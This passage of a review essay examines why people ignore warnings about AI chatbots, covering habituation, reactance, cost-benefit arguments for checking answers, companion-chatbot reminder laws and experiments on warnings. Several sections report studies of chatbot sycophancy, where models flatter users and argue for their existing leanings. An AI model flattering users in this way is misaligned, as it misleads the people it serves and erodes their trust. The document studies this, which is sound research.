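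The second experiment measured behaviour on people's own phones over three weeks. Vance and colleagues built an app store and told 102 students that someone else ran it. Each weekday the students downloaded three apps and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose permissions would let it charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. As far as the students knew, the researchers had nothing to do with the store, so the rules were a third-party warning and the list of permissions was the store's own disclaimer.

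For 55 of the students, the list always had the same design. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks. For the other 47, the design changed every time, drawing on sixteen versions, half of them animated. This group also began at 87% but fell only to 76%. Changing the design slowed habituation but didn't stop it. At that pace, the second group would take almost nine weeks to fall as far as the first did in three, but the experiment ended too soon to test this. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, though this estimate was imprecise.

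The students still cared about the danger. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at an average of 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. But all the apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one came to no harm. Some of the decline may therefore have been learning from experience, as the first view describes. The changing designs are the best evidence that attention also mattered, because a new colour or animation gives people no new information about the danger.

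People may stop noticing chatbot disclaimers faster than this. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day and had to accept or reject each one, whereas the disclaimer under the chat box appears with every question and requires no response. People can also carry a habit from one warning to another. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people remembered how they had responded to previous security warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk was different. In another experiment, after a rapid series of identical messages, only 14% of people immediately recognised that the content had changed. The investor may therefore have ignored the FCA's notice out of habit the first time she saw it, because it resembled many other warnings.

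Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies of how people respond to or learn from security warnings. None of the studies tested whether the effects lasted or carried over to new situations.

### How often warnings work

Despite these obstacles, product warnings usually do some good. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior* (Cox et al., 1997) combined studies that compared people who had a warning with people who had none, and found that warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and non-students. *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reports that, across the 79 comparisons in those 15 studies, warnings raised compliance by an average of 15.7%. If that figure is in percentage points, a warning would raise the number of people acting safely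 from, say, 40 in 100 to about 56.

In a third of the comparisons, however, the warning had no effect or made people behave less safely. Inattention could explain the cases with no effect, but not those where the warning made people behave less safely, because people who never noticed it would have behaved as if it were not there. Unless those cases were due to chance, they need another explanation.

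*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) covers a much larger set of 66 articles and reports effects as correlations, which can be compared between stages. For labels intended to make people cut down or stop, the correlation was 0.32 for attention, 0.37 for comprehension and 0.31 for recall, then fell to 0.22 for judgement and 0.18 for behaviour. These labels seem to lose most of their effect after people have noticed and understood them, which fits poorly with the second view. Labels about using a product safely had a higher correlation for behaviour, 0.39, even though theirs for judgement was only 0.21. The two correlations for behaviour convert to *d* values of about 0.37 and 0.85.

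A warning to check a chatbot's answers is a safe-use warning, so the larger figure is somewhat encouraging. But a power tool's instructions usually apply every time someone uses it, while a chatbot's user has to work out which answers need checking. The 2017 analysis also found that labels worked better as part of a wider campaign that had already introduced their message. The FCA's notice might therefore do more good by making the investor receptive to a reminder in the chat window than it does on its own.

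### Once a chatbot user has seen the warning

If inattention is the main obstacle, a warning about a chatbot should work once people have seen and understood it. Getting people to notice one is fairly easy in a short experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Of those shown a label identifying it as AI, 97.8% recalled the label afterwards, and 79.1% of another group recalled a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Some people may have guessed, since 29.5% of those shown no label also reported seeing one. But even if people who missed the label guessed at the same rate, about 97% must have noticed it. The notice about persuasion also reduced how far the chatbot changed people's opinions, as the second view predicts.

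People miss some notices, and researchers may then exclude those people from the results. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), 6 of 40 people reading news articles said that in at least one session they had not noticed or read a statement about the use of AI. The researchers excluded all six from the analysis. That makes sense for a study of how people respond to a statement they have read, but it removes the failures this view describes. An experiment that does this may overestimate how well the notice would work on the public.

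Making people acknowledge a warning may not change their behaviour. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up disclaimers on 669 people who were writing about their political opinions with AI assistance. One version warned that AI tends to make such opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge the pop-up before they edited the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own. The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how many people edited the AI's text or preferred it. The paper concludes that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. However, people may have clicked on the pop-ups without reading them, which would be consistent with the second view. In one of the security experiments that Vance and colleagues list, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than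 half of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tried to avoid habituation by making each warning specific. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that sent each exchange to an outside AI model for checking, by default one from a different company. If the model suspected flattery, overconfidence or some other fault, a small flag appeared under the answer, and users could click on it to see an explanation, with the suspect passage highlighted. After two weeks, nearly all the users said they were more aware of the possible harms of AI, but this did not necessarily lead to any discernible change in behaviour. One user reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot was flattering.

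A user who has seen a flag or pop-up may still not have the warning in mind when she makes her decision. That is less likely with a banner that stays in view throughout the conversation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that such a banner lowered people's opinion of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

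## Third view: warnings provoke resistance

Inattention can't explain why some product warnings make people behave less safely. A third explanation is that people take in the warning, resent being told what to do, and defend their freedom to choose. The investor reads the FCA's notice, thinks "I'll decide how I use it", and accepts the savings limit on her screen partly out of defiance.

### A freedom and a threat to it

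The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. When a message or rule threatens something a person feels free to do, such as asking a chatbot about her savings, the threat produces reactance. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, describes reactance as an unpleasant state that pushes her to win the freedom back. The most direct way is to do what the message warns against. If enough people do so, the warning backfires, which psychologists call a boomerang effect.

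*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* points out that people can also restore a freedom indirectly, by changing what they think or by exercising some other freedom. The investor might decide that the FCA knows nothing about chatbots, or follow this notice and ignore the next one.

In Brehm's theory, reactance grows with the value a person places on a freedom and with the severity of the threat to it. Someone who tried a chatbot once and disliked it loses nothing if a regulator tells her to be careful with it. The investor could lose a free adviser that is available at any hour and never makes her feel stupid. According to the first view, she discounts the notice because her twenty good answers are evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Under this one, she does so because those answers have made her value the freedom to use it.

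The FCA's notice is only a mild threat to her freedom, though, because the regulator tells her to verify what the AI says but doesn't stop her from using it. An employer who bans chatbots threatens her freedom much more, so the theory predicts that she will resist the employer more than the regulator.

### How researchers measure it

Reactance is a state of mind, so researchers have to ask people about it. Many use questions based on the work of Dillard and Shen, who treat reactance as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used four statements about the threat to freedom, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". It used four more items for anger and three that asked whether the person's thoughts during the video were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance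 score was the average of the anger and critical-thought items.

Some researchers ask people to write down their thoughts instead. In *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), participants typed whatever came to mind as they looked at campaign images. Two of the researchers then split the answers into single clauses, set aside those that expressed feelings, and judged whether the rest related to the campaign's message.

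Averaging anger and critical thoughts can hide the difference between resistance and disagreement. Suppose two users rate the seven items from 1 to 7 after reading the FCA's notice. The first calmly thinks the FCA is wrong about chatbots, so she gives the four anger items a 1 and the three critical-thought items a 6. Her score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 6) ÷ 7, or about 3.1. The second has few objections but hates being lectured, so she gives the anger items a 4 and the critical-thought items a 2. Her score is (4 × 4 + 3 × 2) ÷ 7, which is the same, although only the second user is reacting as Brehm described.

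### Violent television and cream cheese

Two rival theories predict how a warning label changes a product's appeal. The tainted-fruit theory holds that people want the product less because it might harm them. Under the forbidden-fruit theory, which is based on reactance, they want it more because someone has told them to stay away. The theories differ most over warnings from an authority such as the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health. The Surgeon General's name should make a warning more credible, but it also puts more pressure on people to obey.

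In 1996 Bushman and Stack published three experiments on labels for violent television programmes, which Wren summarises in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Warning labels made people more interested in the programmes, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General. The labels particularly attracted people whose questionnaire answers showed a tendency to defy instructions. A warning that advised viewer discretion also raised interest more than a plain statement that the film contained violence.

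*Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012) includes the abstract of a later study of 900 people in five age groups, from nine-year-olds to adults. Warning labels made people of all ages more interested in violent programmes, but information labels did not. Participants only read descriptions and rated how much they wanted to watch, so the study did not measure what they would have watched.

Bushman's 1998 experiment measured both desire and behaviour. He told 360 students they were evaluating cream cheese for a consumer research project and let them choose between full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free. A third of the students saw no labels. Another third saw an information label on each cheese, and the full-fat label read "In this product, 90% of the calories come from fat". For the rest, the label also said that the Surgeon General had determined that eating high-fat food increases the risk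 of heart disease. The experimenter said a review committee had required the labels, so as far as the students knew, the labels came from outside the company that made the cheese.

Students who saw the warning wanted to taste the full-fat cheese slightly more than students who saw only the information (*d* = 0.18), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bushman concluded that the warning had made people want the cheese more, but that holds only in comparison with the information label. Students who saw the warning did not want the cheese significantly more than students who saw no label, and their average was slightly lower. The information label reduced desire compared with no label (*d* = 0.27). The experiment therefore shows no sign of a boomerang effect, though adding the Surgeon General's warning may have weakened the effect of the information.

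When the students chose a cheese to eat, the warning and the information label moved them towards the lower-fat cheeses by about the same amount compared with no label (*d* = 0.24 and 0.22, respectively). If the warning annoyed them, they still followed it. A researcher who had asked only about desire would have missed this effect.

Bushman had expected the difference between desire and choice. People often say that television violence harms others but not themselves, but it is hard to say the same about fat clogging arteries. Chatbot errors may be more like television violence, since the investor can easily believe that chatbots mislead careless people and not her. The students also had a lower-fat cheese in front of them, while she would have to look up the right savings limit.

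Even the small difference in desire may not have been caused by reactance. Bushman deliberately did not ask about anger or threats to freedom, because he feared that such questions would reveal the purpose of the study. The warning named the Surgeon General and mentioned heart disease, while the information label did neither, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of authority from the effect of the risk.

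### When a warning looks like honesty

People can buy more of a product after a warning for reasons other than defiance. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) describe the experiments mentioned earlier, in which warnings cut purchases at once but raised them after a delay. In the first, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes and could order packs at $2 each. In the second, 74 women who used artificial sweetener saw an advertisement for a new sweetener. The table shows the average number of packs ordered.

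| Product | Timing | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Delivery within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes | Delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener | Offered straight after the advertisement | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener | Offered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

These reversals are striking, but each average comes from only about twenty people. The group that ordered 5.16 packs of cigarettes on average had a standard deviation of 7.38, so a few very large orders probably account for much of the result.

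Steinhart and colleagues attribute the reversal to trust. A warning makes people worry about side effects, but it also makes the advertisement seem more honest because it mentions a drawback. When the purchase or the advertisement is far off in time, people focus less on details and more on their general impression. In another experiment, 76 men saw an advertisement for a hair-loss drug, with or without a warning that it could cause weight gain. Immediately afterwards, the men found the two versions equally trustworthy. Two weeks later, men who had seen the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 for men who had not.

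In a follow-up on the sweetener advertisement, general memories, such as having seen a warning, made up 20.9% of what people recalled within minutes and 63.2% of what they recalled days later. They may therefore have remembered that the company was frank but forgotten what the warning said. When the researchers tried in pilot studies to present the warning as voluntary, most participants did not believe them, so a company may get credit for candour even when people assume it had no choice.

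None of this involves a threat to anyone's freedom. The warnings were disclaimers, and a chatbot company's own disclaimer could work the same way if users come to see the company as honest. The FCA's notice should not, because it doesn't make the company seem more honest. Earlier sections described two other ways a warning might backfire without provoking resistance: it can give people an idea they would not have had, or reassure them by stating better odds than they feared. A boomerang effect is therefore weak evidence of reactance unless researchers also find anger or a sense of pressure.

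### Resentment of chatbots, and of warnings about them

Most experiments on reactance and AI have tested how people respond when the AI tells them what to do. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 Americans to imagine being about to act against good advice, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each participant described the plan to a chatbot, which tried to change their mind. One version of the chatbot gave blunt orders, one made polite suggestions, and one voiced disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself.

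On scales from 1 to 7, the blunt chatbot provoked more anger than the polite one (2.45 against 1.73) and a stronger sense of threat to freedom (2.75 against 2.00). People also found the polite chatbot more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62), though some called it boring. The chatbot that expressed disapproval indirectly provoked about as much anger as the blunt one, so people resented indirect pressure too.

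The experiment suggests that wording matters, but not that reactance is a powerful force, since average anger stayed well below the middle of the scale even when the messages were blunt orders. Cox and colleagues also told participants what to intend, so nobody was defending their own habits, and they recorded only what people said about the messages. Most importantly, the warnings came from the chatbot and concerned people's dinner or spending, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to warnings about the chatbot itself.

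Giving a reason may reduce resistance. In *Don't touch that dial*, people judged changes that a smart thermostat made to its settings. When the thermostat explained a change, average anger fell from 1.77 to 1.49 and critical thoughts from 2.83 to 2.44. An experiment by Meinhardt and colleagues, which Cox and colleagues cite, is closer to the investor's case because it involved something people enjoy using, social media. Attempts to reduce their use provoked reactance when people thought the attempts didn't suit their situation.

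No one appears to have published an experiment that measures reactance to a caution about an AI tool. The claim that users resent such cautions therefore rests on analogy with television, food, thermostats and social media.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

Companion chatbots act as friends, partners or confidants, and their users may have more to lose than someone who asks a chatbot about savings. Some American states now require these chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI. These notices are disclaimers because the operator displays them, but a third party, the state, requires them.

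The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required reminders for all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that. A New York law requires reminders every three hours for all users of companion chatbots, including a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion.

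California has since gone further for children. In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law removes the three-hour reminder. It requires periodic notices that the chatbot is AI, and by default limits children to one hour in a session and two hours a day (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively or claiming to be conscious. The time limits and the rules about flattery do not depend on whether a child heeds a warning. The law takes effect in January 2027, but most of the duties begin in July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

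In a February 2026 opinion paper in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, two public-health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argued against routinely reminding users that a chatbot is not human. Campos-Castillo explained their reasoning to Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*. People who feel close to a chatbot usually know that it is not human, and some confide in it for that reason, because they expect it not to judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more, which could deepen their attachment. It might also sadden people who get comfort from a companion they know to be artificial. The researchers worry most that a reminder could lead an isolated and vulnerable person to attempt suicide in the hope of joining the chatbot in its reality.

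Of this view's claims, the one that users already know they are talking to an AI has the most data behind it. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that she and Campos-Castillo had studied what users of the companion app Replika wrote about it, and found long friendships and romances with what people fully understood to be an AI. Some users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved unexpectedly, but a scheduled notice may feel quite different from erratic behaviour by the companion itself. The predictions that reminders will increase confiding, sadness or suicide are inferred from related research. Testing them would mean studying people in crisis, and Laestadius points out that the chatbot companies hold most of the relevant data. Even so, UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*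 reports that the two researchers think carefully worded and timed reminders may be useful in some contexts.

The case for reminders also combines data on the danger with an untested remedy. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people, in which those who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may simply have chosen to use it more, and the trial did not test reminders. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to add notices that a chatbot is not human. Researchers who study chatbot addiction, quoted by Neuroscience News, suggest that reminders within the chat could help.

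Supporters can also reply that a reminder may help someone who already knows the fact, as warnings on familiar products sometimes do. Laestadius accepts that a person can know a chatbot is not human and still feel that it is a little sentient. Supporters hope a reminder would weaken that feeling, while she and Campos-Castillo fear that weakening it could harm a vulnerable person. One experiment found that a plain "This chatbot is AI" label did not reduce a chatbot's influence, but influence is a different outcome from attachment or distress.

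Sadness and confiding are not reactance either. A user who resented the reminders might stay longer with her companion out of defiance, but neither side has evidence on whether this happens.

### Resisting, disagreeing or not caring

If the investor ignores the FCA's notice, researchers cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she resents it, thinks it mistaken or doesn't care. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework* recommends asking people why they ignored a cue, since they may not have noticed or understood it. The table shows what researchers should find for someone who understood the notice.

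| | Feels pressured and angry | Has critical thoughts | Effect of gentler wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists | Yes | Yes | Should follow the advice more |
| Disagrees | No | Yes | Little change |
| Doesn't care | No | No | Little change |

The chatbot experiments described earlier show little sign of strong resistance. People who saw a banner about sycophancy thought less of the chatbot, though resistance should have made them want to defend it. The pop-ups about AI writing did not reliably make writers favour the AI's text. But people recruited for a short experiment may not feel that anyone is threatening a tool they value.

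In a better test, researchers would recruit people who use a chatbot every day and people who rarely use one. Some would read "You must check every figure", others would read the same facts followed by "It's up to you whether to check", and a third group would read nothing. The researchers would measure anger and feelings of pressure separately from critical thoughts, then see who accepted a wrong answer. If reactance is the main obstacle, the order to check should make daily users angriest, and they should accept more wrong answers after reading it than after reading the gentler version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in desire for cream cheese in Bushman's study, the researchers would need nearly 500 people in each group, about four times as many as Bushman had.

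## Fourth view: users are often right to discount warnings

According to the fourth explanation, the investor may have discounted the warning without making a mistake such as misjudging experience, skimming a notice or defying a regulator. If her chatbot rarely errs on the questions she asks, checking every answer could be a greater burden than the errors would be.

### The price of following advice

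Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about computer security. For years, experts and companies had told people to choose strong passwords, inspect web addresses for signs of fraud and heed their browser's security warnings. Most people didn't, and many experts called them lazy or ignorant. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, replied that the advice was a bad bargain. Everyone who follows a precaution pays for it every day in time and effort, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. It is worth following only if

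cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

His clearest example is phishing, in which criminals copy a website, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering. That averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. Someone who spends a minute a day inspecting web addresses uses 365 minutes a year, 164 times what she could expect to save even if the habit protected her perfectly. Counting the stolen money adds little to the case for the advice, because American phishing losses came to about 33 cents a year per person online, and banks usually refunded them.

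Herley could find no evidence that a browser warning about a site's security certificate had ever saved a user from harm. He thinks experts go wrong by describing the worst that could happen, while users respond to what usually happens.

The argument shows that users lost little by ignoring the advice, but not that they had worked this out. Someone who never read the advice would have saved just as much time. Herley ran no experiment, and he admits that good data on how often attacks succeed are scarce. Harm may also have been rare partly because some people were already taking precautions. He wants the people who give advice to find out how often each harm occurs, put the most useful advice first and withdraw whatever is out of date, but he does not tell users to ignore advice.

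### Three minutes to check an answer

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose checking an answer takes 3 minutes, 2% of answers are wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors. Each check has a 1.6% chance of preventing a mistake (0.02 × 0.80). Checking every answer saves time only if a mistake would waste more than just over three hours (3 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 188 minutes).

The table applies this to three questions, with invented costs.

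| Question | Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Average time saved by a check | Worth 3 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much sugar goes in a sponge cake? | 30 minutes to bake another | 0.5 minutes | No |
| What is this year's savings limit? | 4 hours of calls and forms | 3.8 minutes | Just |
| How much of this medicine can I take? | 10 days of illness | 230 minutes | Yes |

Minutes are a crude measure of the harm from a wrong dose, which might do nothing or might kill someone, but the answer would be the same for any plausible figure.

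A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under all three answers. Suppose someone asks 95 questions about cakes and 5 about medicines. If she follows the warning and checks every answer, she spends 300 minutes and saves nearly 1,200 on average, so checking everything is much better than checking nothing. But she spends 285 of those minutes on the cake answers, which saves only 46. If she checked only the medicine answers, she would spend 15 minutes and save 1,152. After checking so many cake answers for so little benefit, she may decide the warning is a waste of time and stop checking the medicine answers too.

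In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they verified AI answers selectively, 38% always and 11% never. One said they were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, the subject was unfamiliar or the answer seemed illogical. These are self-reports, and people may check less than they say.

Choosing which answers to check by the stakes is probably safer than choosing by how the answers look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a group that received no indication of how uncertain the AI was did not check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones.

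How hard an answer is to check also depends on who is checking it. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that patchy internet access, expensive mobile data and paywalled journals make verification harder. If a check takes 15 minutes, a mistake has to waste nearly 16 hours before checking every answer saves time.

Checks can also raise false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly casts doubt on 5% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it will catch 16 of the 20 wrong ones but also flag 49 of the 980 right ones, so three-quarters of the alarms will be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested AI tools that check citations, similarly concludes that checking is useful mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the results afterwards.

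### Wolves and puppies

Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, argue that many official warnings are like a village alarm that sounds the same for a wolf as for a puppy. Puppies are far more common, so the villagers soon ignore the alarm.

The main example is Proposition 65, a California law that makes businesses warn customers about chemicals that can cause cancer or harm reproduction. These warnings are disclaimers because the businesses display them, although the state requires them to. By 2018 the list had more than 800 chemicals. A business could need a warning for a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, less than one ten-thousandth of the risk from smoking.

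In an earlier survey, Viscusi had asked adults in Illinois to imagine similar wording on a box of breakfast cereal. More than a third rated the cereal as at least as risky as a pack of cigarettes. The survey measured opinion, but it suggests that people who take such a warning seriously can badly overestimate the danger. Other people see so many of these warnings that they stop noticing them, and may then miss one about a serious risk.

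People can also lose something good by heeding a warning. In 2001 the FDA advised women of childbearing age to avoid fish that are high in mercury. Supermarket records later showed that the households at risk bought less fish of every kind, and so lost healthy fats along with the mercury. One study that Robinson and colleagues cite valued the resulting harm to health at about $30 per household. The same households would have gained $587 each by switching to low-mercury fish. Users who give up chatbots altogether after reading that they make mistakes are making the same error as shoppers who give up fish.

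Robinson and colleagues therefore judge a warning by everyone it affects. They count the benefit to people who rightly stop using a product, then subtract the loss to people who wrongly stop and the worry the warning causes people who keep using it.

### The case against mandatory disclaimers

Green and Armstrong go further and argue that governments should not require disclaimers in advertising without experimental evidence that they do more good than harm. They reviewed 18 experiments and reported that the disclaimers caused confusion in every one. In the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions, they found the disclaimers useless or harmful.

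Green and Armstrong also ran an experiment for a court case about dentists in Florida. Dentists who advertised a certain credential in dental implants had to add a disclaimer that the state dental board did not recognise the organisation behind it. Interviewers showed advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom had the credential, to 317 people in shopping malls and asked which dentist they would recommend to a friend. Without the disclaimer, 13% chose the dentist who lacked the credential, compared with 21% when it was included.

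This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each of those two percentages comes from only about a hundred people, so chance could explain the difference between them (95% confidence interval: about −2 to 18 percentage points). The friend was imaginary, and the disclaimer cast doubt on a qualification that Green and Armstrong consider genuine.

In one of the 18 experiments Green and Armstrong reviewed, which involved 600 doctors and pharmacists, a disclaimer reduced wrong answers about whether two drug companies were connected from 58% to 46%. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that disclaimers increased confusion every time. They accept that ordinary product warnings usually help. Their evidence does show that an accurate disclaimer can fail to improve decisions, which is a good reason to test its effect on decisions before requiring it.

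### Warnings that go out of date

A warning can also remain in place after the fault it describes has been largely fixed. If a new model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, checking every answer saves time only if a mistake would waste more than about 31 hours, instead of three. A user who then stops checking minor points is behaving sensibly, even though the warning on her screen has not changed.

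But some faults persist while others become rarer. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency had shown no significant trend since 2024. A two-year-old warning that chatbots tend to agree with their users is still accurate, and a user who dismisses it because models have improved is wrong.

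### Does the advice help?

Even if the warning is accurate, the fault may do little damage. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 on about 1,500 American adults. Each person made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a fund, or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions on their own and others after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The researchers gave no warning about the chatbot and recorded what people chose, often with real money at stake.

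The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. But on questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to it were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

Talking to the chatbot also brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive of people's leanings, this convergence almost disappeared.

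Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. An experienced user who discounts a warning about sycophancy may therefore already be correcting for it, though her correction will be too small if a chatbot flatters her more than she is used to. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity, such as politics.

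Medical decisions are a harder test of this view, and people commonly use AI to help with them. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health research group KFF in which 41% of American adults who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical cases written by doctors. Participants imagined having the symptoms, then chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Again, the study did not test warnings, and although it measured decisions, they were about imaginary illnesses.

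Overall, participants chose the right course of action only 43% of the time. Those with a chatbot did no better at this than the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Yet when the chatbots were given the full cases directly, they chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

Much of that knowledge was lost in conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the person left important information out of their first message. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

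This may help explain why the two experiments had different results. Conlon and Schwardmann supplied a first message that described the problem, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants had to work out which symptoms mattered. The investor's question about the savings limit is simple to ask. But if she asked whether to move her pension, she might not think to mention her debts, and the chatbot could give an answer that didn't suit her situation even though every fact in it checked out.

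The medical trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. Newer ones may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether patients would benefit. Newer models aren't necessarily better at judging urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o judged the urgency of cases correctly 42.0% of the time, and the later GPT-5, which has since had several successors, did so 45.5% of the time. Both caught all 28 of the most urgent cases but tended to rate the others as more urgent than they were.

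### Misjudged benefits and other people's losses

A user can weigh a tool's drawbacks against its benefits only if she knows roughly what the benefits are, and her own impression is a poor guide. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people researched cars using either ordinary web search or an AI search tool. The people with the AI tool found the experience more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues also review an experiment in which adding explanations to a chatbot's answers made the answers seem better but also made people rely more on the wrong ones. The investor's satisfaction with her twenty answers may be similarly misleading, and even if all twenty were correct, she would learn little about rare errors.

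She may also leave out other people's losses. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and a false one would take 2 hours of her time and 50 of her client's. A check saves the lawyer 1.9 minutes on average, using the error rate and checking time above, so she will not spend 3 minutes on it if she thinks only of herself. If she also counts her client's time, the check saves 50 minutes on average. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations from AI tools, which gives lawyers a stronger reason of their own to check.

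Companies can push losses onto their customers in the same way. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, the airline argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### When discounting is sound

The investor can reasonably ignore the FCA's advice to verify when she asks what a bond is. A slightly wrong definition would do her little harm, and she would probably come across a better one before she spent any money. Ignoring a warning is also reasonable when a mistake would soon be obvious and easy to undo, as with the cake, or when the warning describes a fault that newer models no longer have.

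Discounting a warning is a bad idea when a mistake by the chatbot would stay hidden, do lasting damage or hurt somebody else. It is also a bad idea when the user may have left something important out of her question, because the chatbot's general reliability is then weak evidence that this particular answer is right.

The savings limit is worth checking because a mistake could go unnoticed for months. If she can find the official figure in one minute, checking is worthwhile as long as she would lose more than about an hour to a mistake.

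## Does believing a warning reduce the tool's influence?

If warnings fail mainly because users don't pay attention to them, a user who has read and believed one should be harder to mislead. Most direct tests concern sycophancy, because researchers can instruct a chatbot to flatter people, warn some of them, and compare what they think afterwards.

Suppose the investor has quarrelled with her brother after sharply refusing him a loan in front of the family. She describes the scene to her chatbot, which replies that she set a healthy boundary. She has read that chatbots tend to take their users' side, and she believes it. Does that belief make her any less sure that she was right?

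### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

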